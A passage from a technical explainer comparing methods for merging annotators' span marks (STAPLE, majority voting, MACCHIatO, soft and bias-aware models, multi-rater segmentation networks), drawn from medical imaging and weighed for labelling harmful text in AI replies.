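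With many annotators, it stops mattering much who marked the unit, because the weights in any large group average out. The log-odds then depend only on the vote share *f*:

log-odds ≈ *s* × *f* + *o*

The slope *s* and the offset *o* are the same for every unit, so a unit enters the mask when its vote share exceeds −*o*/*s*. Let *m* be the average weight of a mark, *u* the average amount that an omission subtracts, *c* the log-odds of the prior, and *J* the number of annotators. The cut-off is then

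(*u* − *c*/*J*)/(*m* + *u*).

A large agreed background has much the same effect even when there are few annotators. It gives everyone a specificity close to 1, which makes the weights of their marks large and relatively similar. A mark from E counts 30% as much as one from A in the ten-clause reply and 63% as much in the hundred-clause reply.

The formula also shows why the cut-off falls below one half. More background lowers the cut-off by increasing *m*, which is in the denominator. More annotators lower it by reducing the influence of the prior term *c*, which is negative when the marked class is rare and so works against including a unit. With *m* = 5, *u* = 1 and *c* = −3.4, the cut-off is 0.28 for five annotators and 0.18 for 37.

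### Thirty-seven outlines of a brain

To test the theory, Van Leemput and Sabuncu used brain scans of 39 people, each with manual outlines of ten structures such as the hippocampus. Software warped the outlines from other people's brains to fit a given scan, and each warped outline counted as one annotator. For 20 of the scans, they merged 5, 15 or 37 outlines with STAPLE and looked for the cut-off on vote share that best reproduced STAPLE's result.

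They tried three variants. "Basic" is the original method on the whole image, with the average vote share as the prior. "Restricted" leaves out all voxels on which the annotators agree. "Advanced" also leaves them out, favours annotators who are better than random, and estimates the prior from the data.

| Annotators | Basic: cut-off | Basic: Dice | Restricted: cut-off | Restricted: Dice | Advanced: cut-off | Advanced: Dice |
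|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 15 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| 37 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.99 |

The Dice scores compare STAPLE's mask with the best cut-off mask. For the Basic variant they are almost perfect throughout, so a cut-off would have given nearly the same mask. With five annotators, two marks are enough to meet the cut-off of 0.30, as for clause 5 in the long reply. With 37 annotators, only about six marks are needed.

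Without the agreed voxels, the cut-offs stay closer to one half, and with five annotators the result is no longer a simple cut-off. The estimated reliabilities have the most influence in this case, but the algorithm also has the most trouble finding the best estimates.

EM improves its solution in every round, but it can get stuck at one that is better than its close neighbours and worse than a more distant one. In the Restricted variant with five annotators, STAPLE missed the best solution in 55% of cases. Many of these misses were probably fortunate, because STAPLE settled on the sensible mask when the model's best solution was an inverted one. Without the agreed background, the model can explain the marks almost equally well by swapping inside and outside and treating every annotator as worse than random. Only the prior distinguishes the two explanations, and it favoured the inverted one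 in 46% of cases.

The Advanced variant rules out the inverted masks, so its failures are easier to interpret. With five annotators, trying 100 different starting points led to a better solution in 23% of cases. Van Leemput and Sabuncu also searched for better masks directly, changing one voxel at a time. On average, they found masks more than 100,000 times as probable under the model as STAPLE's, but a more probable mask isn't necessarily closer to the real anatomy.

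### When it matters who marked

Reliability estimates can still change a result. Warfield and colleagues merged five outlines of part of a prostate, all drawn by the same expert. The consensus contained every voxel that at least three outlines included. It also contained some voxels that only two included, provided those two were among the better outlines. A cut-off on the vote share can't do this, because it treats all voxels with two votes alike.

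Another of their tests is weaker evidence against majority voting. One of three simulated annotators outlined a square perfectly, another drew it ten columns too far left, and the third drew it ten columns too far right. STAPLE recovered the square and gave the first annotator a sensitivity and specificity of 1. But a majority vote would also have recovered the square, because every column inside it was marked by at least two annotators and every column outside it by at most one. STAPLE's advantage in this test was that it also estimated each annotator's reliability.

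In *Label Fusion Strategy Selection*, Robitaille and Duchesne (2012) made a broader comparison of plain voting, STAPLE and shape-based averaging on simulated ellipses and ellipsoids, merging ten distorted copies at a time. Shape-based averaging is a kind of voting that weights each vote by the voxel's distance from that outline's edge. STAPLE did best when the copies varied widely in quality. Shape-based averaging did best when they were about equally good, and plain voting never clearly beat both. Robitaille and Duchesne applied all three methods only to the disputed pixels, which they report significantly improved STAPLE's results.

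### A collapse on small ellipses

STAPLE performed much worse in more recent simulations. In *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (July 2026), Renjie He drew ellipses and circles of known size and simulated annotators who shift the boundary and mislabel random pixels. With five annotators and a shape covering 19.6% of the image, STAPLE's Dice score against the true shape was 0.86, compared with 0.92 for majority voting. STAPLE's score fell sharply with smaller shapes. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the prevalence and the scores.

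| Prevalence | Voting: Dice | STAPLE: Dice | Share of image in STAPLE's mask, if it covers the whole shape | Dice of a union with 5% random false marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3% | 0.89 | 0.43 | 34% | 0.48 |
| 4.9% | 0.84 | 0.28 | 30% | 0.31 |
| 1.9% | 0.75 | 0.14 | 25% | 0.15 |
| 0.9% | 0.61 | 0.08 | 22% | 0.07 |
| 0.5% | 0.56 | 0.05 | 21% | 0.04 |

According to He, the cause is a feedback loop. When the shape is small, the sensitivity estimates are based on very few pixels. If these estimates fall, the probabilities inside the shape fall too, which lowers the estimates further, until the mask is empty.

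The scores don't fit this explanation. An empty mask has no overlap with the shape, so its Dice score is 0, not 0.43. A mixture of empty and good masks could average 0.43, but the standard deviation over ten runs would then be far larger than the reported 0.045.

Over-marking fits the scores much better. If STAPLE's mask contains the whole shape, a score of 0.43 means that it covers about 34% of the image, most of it background. A union of the annotators' masks would do roughly the same. If each of five annotators wrongly marks 5% of the background at random, 23% of the background has at least one mark, and the union's scores come close to STAPLE's at every prevalence in the table. A mask that was too small could also score 0.43 if it covered about a quarter of the shape and no background, but the feedback loop gives no reason for the mask to stop shrinking at that size.

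An earlier experiment in the same paper also supports this. With three annotators and an ellipse covering about 17% of the image, a cut-off of 0.167 reproduced STAPLE's mask exactly, which means the mask was the union of the three annotations. With five annotators, the average best cut-off was 0.22, between the values for one mark and two. He interprets these numbers as confirming that STAPLE includes more than majority voting does, so it would be odd if STAPLE started producing empty masks when the background grew.

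When harms are rare, the estimated mask is more likely to be full of harmless text that only one or two people marked than to miss harmful passages. A team that expects empty masks would watch for missed passages and could overlook this error.

These simulations probably exaggerate the problem for medical images, because their annotators scatter false marks over the whole background. Doctors mostly disagree near the edge of an organ, which limits how far the union of their masks can spread. Hamzaoui and colleagues ran STAPLE on real prostate scans, once on the full image and once on a tight box around the organ. The consensus from the full image was only 5% larger, and for the spinal cord the difference was about 1%.

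The paper also reports that 95% of STAPLE's runs, or 19 out of each set of 20 starts, ended at a worse solution than the best one found. The figure is identical for 3, 5, 7 and 10 annotators, which suggests that no two starts ever ended with the same likelihood. This is probably because the starts used different priors. The original STAPLE doesn't update the prior, so each run would have been solving a slightly different problem. The experiment is better evidence that the prior matters, since with five annotators the Dice scores of the best and worst runs differed by 0.54 on average.

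### What each remedy fixes

The remedies for these problems are simple, but they fix different things.

Running STAPLE only on the units the annotators disagree about removes the effect of the background. In the cleaning reply, those are clauses 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8. With their average vote share of 0.44 as the prior, STAPLE selects clauses 6 and 8. Adding back clause 7, which every annotator marked, gives clauses 6 to 8, whether the reply has ten clauses or a thousand. But this leaves little evidence about the annotators. D marked none of the disputed clauses and E marked all of them, so neither influences the result.

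Priors on sensitivity and specificity prevent inverted masks. The Advanced variant adds two imaginary correct labels inside the mask and two outside it for each annotator. In the brain scans, this was enough to make the uninverted mask score better than the inverted one. Priors that also include some imaginary mistakes prevent estimates of exactly 1, and so prevent the infinite weights in the cleaning reply.

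A strong prior can also erase the differences STAPLE is meant to find. One version that He tested has a prior on sensitivity worth 23 imaginary labels. In the first round of the cleaning reply, which has the equivalent of only 3.2 harmful clauses, that prior would change A's sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.79 and E's from 1.00 to 0.85. On small shapes, the scores were almost the same with the prior as without it.

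Restarting from many different points helps when the algorithm gets stuck, as it did in 23% of the five-annotator cases for the Advanced variant, but not when the model's most likely solution is bad. He's paper recommends leaving out the agreed voxels, starting at least ten times and keeping the most likely solution. Without a prior that favours better-than-random annotators, this could make the results worse, because in nearly half of the five-annotator brain cases the most likely solution was probably an inverted mask. The paper also recommends checking that the estimated sensitivities and specificities are plausible, which should catch those cases.

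None of these remedies helps if there are too few annotators. When two people disagree about a unit, the marks alone can't show which of them is wrong, so STAPLE needs at least three independent annotators or some outside information about their quality. For teams of up to ten, He recommends majority voting by default, and advises against STAPLE when the marked class makes up less than 10% of the image. The 10% limit is probably too strict for a team that leaves out the agreed units, since the simulations behind it used the whole image.

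Hamzaoui and colleagues propose another way to avoid the background problem. Their method looks for the mask with the smallest total squared distance from the annotators' masks, where the distance can be 1 minus the Dice score. Units that nobody marked don't affect the Dice score, so they can't affect the result. In the cleaning reply, the total is 0.42 for clauses 6 to 8, against 0.51 for clauses 6 and 7 and 0.53 for clauses 5 to 8. On their medical datasets, the method's masks were usually larger than majority vote's and smaller than STAPLE's. However, the method doesn't estimate reliability, so it gives careless and careful annotators equal weight.

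## Soft masks, graded consensus and models of each annotator

A hard mask treats clause 8 of the cleaning reply, which three of five annotators marked, the same as clause 7, which all five marked. It also leaves out the grades and who gave them. Researchers in medical imaging keep some of this information by training on the vote share, looking for the mask closest to all the annotators' masks, merging graded marks instead of yes-or-no marks, or training a network to predict what each annotator would draw.

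### Training on the vote share

Let *v* be a clause's vote share and *f* a classifier's output for that clause, both between 0 and 1. The usual training loss for yes-or-no questions, cross-entropy, also works when the target is somewhere in between:

*L*(*f*) = −*v* ln *f* − (1 − *v*) ln(1 − *f*)

The slope of the loss is (*f* − *v*)/[*f*(1 − *f*)], which is negative when *f* is below *v* and positive when *f* is above it, so the loss is lowest at *f* = *v*. For clause 8, where *v* is 0.6, the loss is 0.67 at an output of 0.6 and 0.98 at an output of 0.9. If the target were the majority vote, which is 1 for this clause, the loss would keep falling as the output approached 1, and training would push the classifier towards certainty even though the annotators disagreed.

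A team can get the same result without merging the marks. Each time the classifier trains on a clause, the program picks one annotator at random and uses that person's mark as the target. For clause 8, the loss is −ln *f* three-fifths of the time and −ln(1 − *f*) two-fifths of the time. The average is −0.6 ln *f* − 0.4 ln(1 − *f*), which is the loss for the vote share. Single training steps are noisier, but on average they change the classifier in the same way.

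This works because *v* only multiplies the logarithms, so averaging the losses is the same as averaging the targets. It also works for squared error, because the average of (*f* − mark)² over the annotators is (*f* − *v*)² + *v*(1 − *v*), and the last term doesn't depend on *f*.

A classifier gives similar outputs to clauses it can't tell apart, so it learns their average vote share. Both methods also give a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one.

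### Why the Dice loss gives hard answers

Networks that outline medical images often train on the Dice loss, which is 1 minus the Dice score. With soft values, the Dice score of a reply is

Dice = 2 Σ *v*ᵢ*f*ᵢ / (Σ *v*ᵢ + Σ *f*ᵢ).

Suppose a single clause has a vote share of 0.6. An output of 0.6 scores 2 × 0.36/1.2 = 0.6, while an output of 1 scores 2 × 0.6/1.6 = 0.75, so the loss favors an output above the vote share.

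With several clauses, too, the best output for each is always 0 or 1, apart from exact ties. The slope of the score with respect to *f*ᵢ is (2/*S*)(*v*ᵢ − Dice/2), where *S* is the denominator above. Raising an output therefore improves the score if the clause's vote share is more than half the current Dice score, and lowering it improves the score if the share is less than half. In the cleaning reply, outputs equal to the vote shares score only 0.70. The hard mask of clauses 6 to 8 scores 0.77, and that of clauses 5 to 8 scores 0.78, the highest possible. So the Dice loss trains the classifier to be certain about clause 5, which two of five people marked.

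Picking one annotator at a time is also no longer equivalent to averaging, because the target now appears in the denominator. Clauses 6 to 8 average 0.76 over the five annotators and clauses 5 to 8 average 0.74, which reverses the order of the two masks.

### Six ways to train on the same scans

Lemay, Gros and colleagues (2022) compare these choices most directly in *Label fusion and training methods for reliable representation of inter-rater uncertainty*. They used 40 spinal cord scans, each outlined by four people, and the 15 public multiple sclerosis scans outlined by seven experts. They prepared the labels by merging them with STAPLE, averaging them, or picking a random annotator's mask at each pass through the data.

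They combined each kind of label with two training schemes. The conventional scheme rounds all labels to 0 or 1, which turns the average into a majority vote, and uses the Dice loss. The other scheme, SoftSeg, keeps the values in between, replaces the Dice loss with a regression loss, and uses a final layer that pushes outputs less strongly towards 0 and 1. All six combinations used a U-Net, a standard network design for segmenting images.

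The table shows the mean squared difference between the outputs and the vote share (multiplied by 10,000) and how well the spinal cord outlines matched a STAPLE consensus.

| Training scheme | Labels | Distance from vote share: grey matter | Distance from vote share: lesions | Dice score: grey matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | STAPLE | 1.05 | 7.78 | 0.866 |
| Conventional | Average | 1.18 | 7.91 | 0.836 |
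| Conventional | Random annotator | 0.98 | 8.21 | 0.842 |
| SoftSeg | STAPLE | 0.96 | 5.71 | 0.871 |
| SoftSeg | Average | 1.14 | 5.55 | 0.837 |
| SoftSeg | Random annotator | 0.90 | 5.01 | 0.848 |

The training scheme had the clearest effect on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.2 percentage points on the spinal cord and 20.4 on the lesions with the conventional scheme, compared with 2.9 and 2.4 with SoftSeg. The conventional models were overconfident with all three kinds of label, including the hard STAPLE masks.

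SoftSeg was well calibrated even with STAPLE's hard masks, so most of its advantage can't come from labels that preserve disagreement. It changes the rounding, the loss and the final layer together, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The Dice loss, which SoftSeg replaces, is a plausible cause of the difference because it pushes outputs toward 0 and 1.

SoftSeg with averaged labels had the opposite problem and was underconfident. Part of this probably comes from the test, because Lemay and colleagues counted a prediction as right if it matched the STAPLE mask. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to all voxels that 60% of annotators marked, and STAPLE includes all of them. The model has reproduced the vote share, but it is right every time at a confidence of 0.6, so it counts as underconfident. A second, fairer test compared the outputs with the annotators' actual disagreement. Averaged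 labels still led the model to overestimate disagreement, so the problem isn't only an artefact of the first test.

The labels that gave the best accuracy differed between the datasets. On the spinal cord, STAPLE labels did best under both schemes. On the lesions, SoftSeg with averaged labels had the highest combined accuracy score, but its lead over conventional training with STAPLE, which came second, wasn't statistically significant. Models trained on labels from random annotators did significantly worse than the conventional STAPLE model.

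The spinal cord result is weaker than it looks because the reference mask was again STAPLE's, which favours models trained on STAPLE labels. The lesion result favoured the other labels despite the same bias, but each test set had only three of the 15 patients. Neither result is a good reason to choose one kind of label for another task.

Another way to predict the vote share is to split it into hard masks. Amit, Shichrur and colleagues (2023), in *Annotator Consensus Prediction for Medical Image Segmentation with Diffusion Models*, train one network to predict the region that at least one annotator marked, the region that at least two marked, and so on. In the cleaning reply, these masks cover clauses 3 to 8, 5 to 8, 6 to 8, 6 to 7, and 7 alone. Clause 8 is in three of the five masks, so its average across them is 0.6, the same as its vote share.

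Their network is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a mask remains. On five medical tasks, averaging the separate levels gave soft Dice scores of 0.85 to 0.97, while training the same kind of model to produce the vote share directly gave 0.65 to 0.80. Three of the tasks had only four or five test cases, but the gap is large on all five tasks. The gap may be specific to diffusion models, because SoftSeg used averaged labels without a failure of this size.

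### The mask closest to everyone's

MACCHIatO, the method of Hamzaoui and colleagues, finds the consensus mask that minimises the total squared distance to the annotators' masks. Because it measures distance by overlap, text that nobody marked doesn't affect the result. Such text doesn't affect majority voting either, but majority voting labels each unit separately. MACCHIatO compares whole masks, so it can include units that fewer than half of the annotators marked.

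This makes a difference for the dangerous four-step recipe. Suppose A and B mark only the first step, while C, D and E each mark a different later one. No step has a majority, so the majority vote is empty. If the steps are next to each other, the whole recipe has a Dice score of 2 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.4 with each annotator's mask. The squared distances add up to 5 × 0.6² = 1.8, compared with 3 for the first step alone and 5 for an empty mask. The consensus is therefore the whole recipe, which is correct. However, the same arithmetic would join five adjacent harmless clauses if each annotator marked a different one by mistake.

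The published method treats each connected region of marks separately, so that distant lesions don't affect one another. If harmless text separates the steps, each step becomes its own region, marked by at most two of five people, and the consensus again omits the whole recipe. A team would have to treat linked steps as one region to avoid this.

Working by region helps when an annotator overlooks a passage. An annotator who marked nothing in a region is at distance 1 from every non-empty mask there, so they influence whether the region is included but not where its edges are. For example, suppose two of five annotators miss the toxic mixture, one marks clauses 6 and 7, and two mark clauses 5 to 7. Majority voting leaves out clause 5 because only two of the five annotators marked it. MACCHIatO includes it because two of the three who saw the problem marked it.

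On the multiple sclerosis scans, the Dice version's masks were on average 16% larger than the majority-vote masks, while STAPLE's were 151% larger. For the prostate, whose outline is much less disputed, the figures were 0.6% and 22%. To save time, the method adds or removes groups of voxels instead of trying every possible mask, so it may miss the best one.

MACCHIatO can also produce a soft mask, but how soft it is depends on the choice of distance. With the ordinary soft Dice score, almost all the values were close to 0 or 1, as expected from the slope calculation above. On the multiple sclerosis scans, the entropy of these masks, a measure of their uncertainty, was 15% of the entropy of the vote share. Squaring the values in the denominator of the Dice score raised this to 91%.

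### When annotators give more than a yes or no

MACCHIatO needs hard masks as input, and Hamzaoui and colleagues note that extending it to soft masks isn't straightforward. *A Soft STAPLE Algorithm Combined with Anatomical Knowledge* (Kats, Goldberger and Greenspan, 2019) describes a version of STAPLE that accepts soft masks. It lets each annotator give a voxel a probability instead of a mark, so 0.3 means a 30% chance that the voxel belongs to the lesion.

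The algorithm calculates the usual STAPLE probability for every combination of yes-or-no votes that these probabilities allow, then averages the results, weighting each by how likely the combination is. Suppose A is certain that a clause is harmful and B gives it a probability of 0.3. Both have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and the prior is 0.2. The clause's probability of being harmful is 0.94 if B's vote counts as a yes and 0.31 if it counts as a no. The weighted average is 0.3 × 0.94 + 0.7 × 0.31 = 0.50.

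The method updates sensitivity and specificity as ordinary STAPLE does, except that a mark can now be a fraction. With seven annotators, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations for each voxel, so the paper also gives a faster approximation.

Kats and colleagues tested this on the multiple sclerosis scans, where the experts had drawn hard outlines. They made soft masks by enlarging each outline and giving a value of 0.3 to the added voxels that were bright enough to be part of a lesion. A network trained on the soft STAPLE consensus had a Dice score of 0.60 against the ordinary STAPLE mask, compared with 0.58 for a network trained on that mask. With only 15 patients and no measure of how much the scores varied, a gain of 0.02 is weak evidence. The gain also reflects a rule about brightness near the edge of a lesion, because the experts never gave degrees of confidence.

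Soft STAPLE is a poor fit for grades of harm, because it assumes that the hidden truth is yes or no and that a soft mark expresses doubt about it. If a team converted a grade of 1 out of 3 to 0.33, the algorithm would treat a definite but mild insult as text that probably isn't insulting. It would suit annotators who record how sure they are, like the students who could choose "uncertain harmful".

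### Lenient and strict annotators

Warfield, Zou and Wells (2008), in *Validation of image segmentation by estimating rater bias and variance*, offer a model that fits grades better. The hidden truth is now a score on a continuous scale, and

grade = true score + annotator's bias + random error.

An annotator's bias is how far above or below the true score they tend to grade. Their variance measures how much their grades scatter around that tendency. The model gives less weight to annotators with a large variance.

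The mean grade over clauses 5 to 8 of the cleaning reply is 1.65. D's own mean is 0.5 and E's is 2.5, so their biases are −1.15 and 0.85. The biases of A, B and C are −0.15, 0.6 and −0.15. Subtracting each person's bias from their grade for clause 8 changes the grades from 0, 2, 1, 0 and 2 to 0.15, 1.4, 1.15, 1.15 and 1.15. The corrected grades are much more alike, but their average is still 1.0.

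Removing the biases can't change a clause's average, because the five biases add up to zero and all five people graded every clause. D's leniency lowers every clause's average equally, and E's strictness raises every average equally. If the model weights the annotators differently, removing the biases may shift the averages, but all by the same constant, so the order of the clauses stays the same.

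Bias matters when different people grade different clauses. Suppose only A and D grade clause 6, while only B and E grade clause 8.

| Clause | Graded by | Mean grade | Mean after removing bias | Mean of all five annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A and D | 1.5 | 2.15 | 2.2 |
| 8 | B and E | 2.0 | 1.28 | 1.0 |

Without the correction, the tip looks worse than the instruction to make a toxic gas, because the strictest annotators happened to grade the tip. The correction restores the right order. In a real project, the annotators' biases would have to be estimated from other clauses they had graded in common. *Robust Statistical Fusion of Image Labels* (2012) describes such an arrangement for yes-or-no and category labels, in which many people label small, overlapping parts of a large dataset. The method can also use practice items with known answers.

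Known answers are important for grades too, because the annotators' grades alone can't determine the overall level of the true scores. If every true score were one point higher and every bias one point lower, the model would predict the same grades. *Investigation of Bias in Continuous Medical Image Label Fusion* (Xing, Prince and Landman, 2016) shows that this makes the model's bias indeterminate under maximum likelihood estimation. The calculation above avoided the problem by assuming that the five biases average zero, so it wouldn't detect that all five annotators were too lenient.

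A constant bias is also a crude description of how people grade harm. Everyone, including D, gave a 0 to the advice about rinsing. If D had been the only one to grade it, the correction would have raised its score to 1.15 and made harmless text look mildly harmful. This would happen often in a dataset where most text is harmless. A team could apply the correction only to passages that someone has marked, or use a model in which people differ less at the bottom of the scale.

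Annotators who trained together may have the same bias. Vincent, Gros and Cohen-Adad (2021), in *Impact of individual rater style on deep learning uncertainty in medical imaging segmentation*, measured how many more or fewer voxels each of the seven multiple sclerosis experts marked than the majority vote, and how much that difference varied between patients. The experts formed three distinct groups, one for each hospital centre. Four of them came from the same centre, so they could decide the majority vote on their own, and it would then reflect that centre's habits.

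Vincent and colleagues also trained a separate network on each expert's outlines. Networks trained on experts who marked more tended to be less certain, but the Dice score had almost no relation to bias, because a network can learn a strict or lenient style equally well. Training on the majority vote of all seven experts reduced uncertainty by 30% compared with the average single-expert network. Merging the outlines of experts from only one centre didn't consistently reduce uncertainty, probably because their biases didn't cancel out.

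### Learning each annotator's errors

Annotator D may miss chemical hazards but notice every threat, and a single bias or sensitivity can't represent that difference. Zhang, Tanno and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Human Error from the Ground Truth in Segmentation of Medical Images*, train a network to predict such differences from the image.

They use two connected networks. One estimates the probability that each pixel truly belongs to the lesion. The other estimates, for each annotator and pixel, a confusion matrix, which is a table of how likely the annotator is to give each label for each possible truth. For two classes, it contains the annotator's sensitivity and specificity at that pixel. Combining the two outputs gives a prediction of what the annotator will mark:

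*P*(mark) = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity),

where *p* is the estimated probability of a lesion. Training compares this prediction with the actual mark by cross-entropy. Once training is finished, only the network that estimates the truth is needed to outline a new image.

The marks alone don't determine how to divide the disagreement between the two networks. If annotators mark a certain kind of pixel 60% of the time, the model can set *p* to 0.6 and treat every annotator as perfect, or set *p* to 1 and give every annotator a sensitivity of 0.6. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the annotators' estimated reliability. Among explanations that fit the marks equally well, the penalty selects the one in which the annotators make the most mistakes. Zhang and colleagues prove that this recovers the relevant error rates if the model fits the marks perfectly and annotators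 are, on average, more likely to choose a label when it is correct than when it isn't.

With five simulated annotators on multiple sclerosis scans, the method had a Dice score of 0.68 against the true mask, compared with 0.55 for a network trained on STAPLE labels. Without the penalty it scored 0.66, and with one fixed confusion matrix per annotator it scored 0.62. When each image had only one annotator, the full method scored 0.56 and STAPLE scored 0.36. STAPLE then has no other masks of the same image to compare, but the full method can still learn from similar images marked by other annotators.

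This is a large improvement, but the simulated annotators made systematic changes to a known correct mask, as the method assumes annotators do. The only test with real disagreement used the LIDC-IDRI lung scans, which have no known correct mask, and the reference was a STAPLE-type consensus.

### Several plausible masks for one image

The Probabilistic U-Net, which Simon Kohl and colleagues introduced in 2018, produces a different complete mask each time it runs. It chooses a random code *z* and draws the mask that goes with that code. As Karimijafarbigloo, Khosravi and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation*, write it, the probability of mask *y* for image *x* is

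*p*(*y* | *x*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) *p*(*z* | *x*) d*z*.

During training, an extra network takes the image and one annotator's mask as input and finds codes that would reproduce that mask. A penalty keeps these codes close to those the main model would generate from the image alone. For a new image, the main model can then generate its own codes and use them to draw masks that resemble those of different annotators.

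Whole masks preserve information that vote shares lose. Suppose half of a group marks clauses 6 and 7, and the other half marks clauses 5 to 8. Clauses 5 and 8 each have a vote share of 0.5. Sampling each clause independently from its vote share would produce a mask of clauses 5 to 7 a quarter of the time, although nobody marked that span. A model that generates whole masks can learn that annotators mark clauses 5 and 8 either together or not at all.

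The Probabilistic U-Net doesn't record which annotator drew each mask. *Disentangling Preference and Ambiguity for Controllable Medical Lesion Segmentation* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) adds this with two random codes, one for the annotator's preferences and one for ambiguity in the image. A user can ask for masks that a particular expert or a range of experts might draw.

Researchers usually compare these models by generalised energy distance. This is twice the average distance between a model's masks and the annotators' masks, minus both the average distance among the model's masks and the average distance among the annotators' masks. It is lower when the two sets match in position and variety. On LIDC-IDRI, with 50 masks per image, the Probabilistic U-Net scored 0.217, Liu and colleagues' model 0.108, and the 2026 model of Karimijafarbigloo and colleagues 0.105. The 2026 model also has a module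 that suppresses differences between scanners and another that adjusts fine edges to each annotator's style.

The results for individual annotators on LIDC-IDRI need some caution. Twelve radiologists worked on the dataset, but each image has only four outlines, so Liu and colleagues sorted the outlines by area and assigned them to four "virtual annotators". A model that learns the style of one of these annotators is mostly learning to draw a smaller or larger shape.

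A better test is their dataset of scans from 120 people with cancer of the upper throat, which four real radiologists outlined. The model's mean Dice score against their outlines was 0.82. Separate networks trained for each radiologist averaged 0.79, and the method of Zhang and colleagues scored 0.80. Adding only the code for ambiguity, which allows several answers for the same image, improved the energy distance from 0.364 to 0.257. Adding only the code for preferences, which accounts for who drew the outline, improved it less, to 0.309. With both codes, it was 0.227.

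The 2026 model's advantage for individual annotators is smaller than its paper reports. Its table gives a mean Dice score of 0.908 on LIDC-IDRI, but the four scores beside it average 0.899, slightly below the 0.903 that Liu and colleagues report.

### One true mask or several

These methods make different assumptions about whether there is a correct mask to find.

| Method | What it estimates | Does it assume one truth? |
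|---|---|---|
| Vote share | How many annotators marked each unit | No |
| MACCHIatO | The mask closest to the annotators' masks | No |
| Soft STAPLE | The probability that each unit belongs to a hidden mask | Yes, a yes-or-no mask |
| Bias and variance | A hidden score for each unit | Yes, one score per unit |
| Zhang and colleagues | A hidden mask and each annotator's errors | Yes |
| Probabilistic U-Net | A range of plausible masks | No, it treats every annotator's mask as a realistic answer |
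| Liu and colleagues | Plausible masks for each annotator | No |

Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption of one truth by arguing that a physical object has only one boundary. Karimijafarbigloo and colleagues call a single definitive truth untenable in medical images because the images are ambiguous and experts have different training. Zhang and colleagues concede that the reality probably lies in between. They suggest separating the two kinds of disagreement with information about the annotators, such as years of experience, or with a small set of carefully checked examples.

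The choice affects what happens to D's grade of 0 for clause 6. Whether the two products give off a toxic gas is a matter of fact. If D didn't know that they do, a model that assumes one correct mask can treat the grade as a mistake and estimate how often D misses chemical hazards. A model that produces several plausible masks would keep D's answer, so some of its masks would leave the instruction unmarked. For a joke about refugees, keeping both answers may be right, and a model that assumes one correct mask would count the minority's view as error.

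## Which assumptions hold when the methods are moved to text

STAPLE and related methods will run on any set of marks, because their formulas use only rows of ones and zeros. But whether the result is meaningful depends on assumptions from medical imaging: that a true mask exists, annotators err independently, each annotator's reliability is constant throughout, neighbouring units tend to share a label, the marked class isn't too rare, and the same people mark many items.

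Nobody seems to have published a test of STAPLE, or a closely related method, on harmful spans. Some of the datasets have barely enough annotators for one. *ToxiSpanSE* (2023) had two people mark each toxic code-review comment, and *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) had only three of its six annotators left when it collected toxic spans. The evidence on text therefore comes from other tasks, such as marking names, patients, arguments and hallucinations.

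### Is there a true mask?

A tumour has an edge even if nobody can see it clearly. The nearest counterpart in text is the smallest set of words whose removal makes a reply harmless, but stories with a hateful message have no such set, and some recipes have several.

Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, advise merging annotations only when annotators have little systematic bias, the instructions are clear, and the task is more objective than subjective. Otherwise merging can amplify a bias or discard valid answers. In the shared task described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), systems avoid choosing one answer by predicting either the distribution of people's judgments or each annotator's interpretation.

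Before merging annotators' labels, a safety team can decide for each category whether to use a consensus mask or record the share of annotators who marked each span. A consensus mask can work for dangerous instructions and leaked addresses, but the vote share is a more accurate record for jokes and insinuations.

### Annotators who share a view

The independence assumption fails for scans when experts copy each other or trained at the same hospital. Shared political views can cause the same failure in text on a much larger scale, because people who hold them tend to mark and omit the same passages.

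Suppose five annotators read 100 clauses. All five mark ten threats, two also mark ten jokes about refugees, and nobody marks the other 80 clauses. With the average vote share as its prior, STAPLE labels the jokes harmful. Under its assumptions, two people who almost never mark harmless text would be very unlikely to make the same ten mistakes, so it estimates that the other three have a sensitivity of 0.5. With only 20 unmarked clauses instead of 80, STAPLE labels the jokes harmless and estimates a specificity of 0.67 for the two annotators who marked them. In both cases it treats a difference of opinion as annotator error, and the number of unmarked clauses determines which annotators it rates as less accurate.

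Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds*, call independence a strong assumption but argue that dependencies usually don't change the most probable label. That argument is reasonable when workers happen to make the same mistake on an ambiguous word, but less convincing when one group consistently disagrees with another about one kind of text.

Shared errors also limit what a team gains by recruiting more people. If the errors of every pair of annotators have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* marks is only as precise as the average of

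*n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, five annotators are worth 2.8 independent ones and thirty are worth 4.4. No number of annotators would be worth more than five. Recruiting people with different views lowers the correlation, and reporting vote shares by group shows when a consensus is really one group outvoting another.

### Reliable about what?

An annotator may know a lot about chemicals and miss most veiled threats. Suppose their sensitivity is 0.95 for chemical hazards and 0.4 for threats, with a specificity of 0.98 for both. In STAPLE's weighted vote, an omission should then subtract 2.98 for a chemical hazard and 0.49 for a threat. If the two harms are equally common, STAPLE's single sensitivity for this annotator would be 0.675, and every omission would subtract 1.10, which is too much for threats and too little for chemical hazards.

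*An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) lists several extensions of STAPLE that let annotator performance vary within the data, and another, COLLATE, that lets difficulty vary across the image. In text, position is a poor guide to either. An annotator may tire towards the end of a long reply, but what a sentence is about probably matters more than where it appears.

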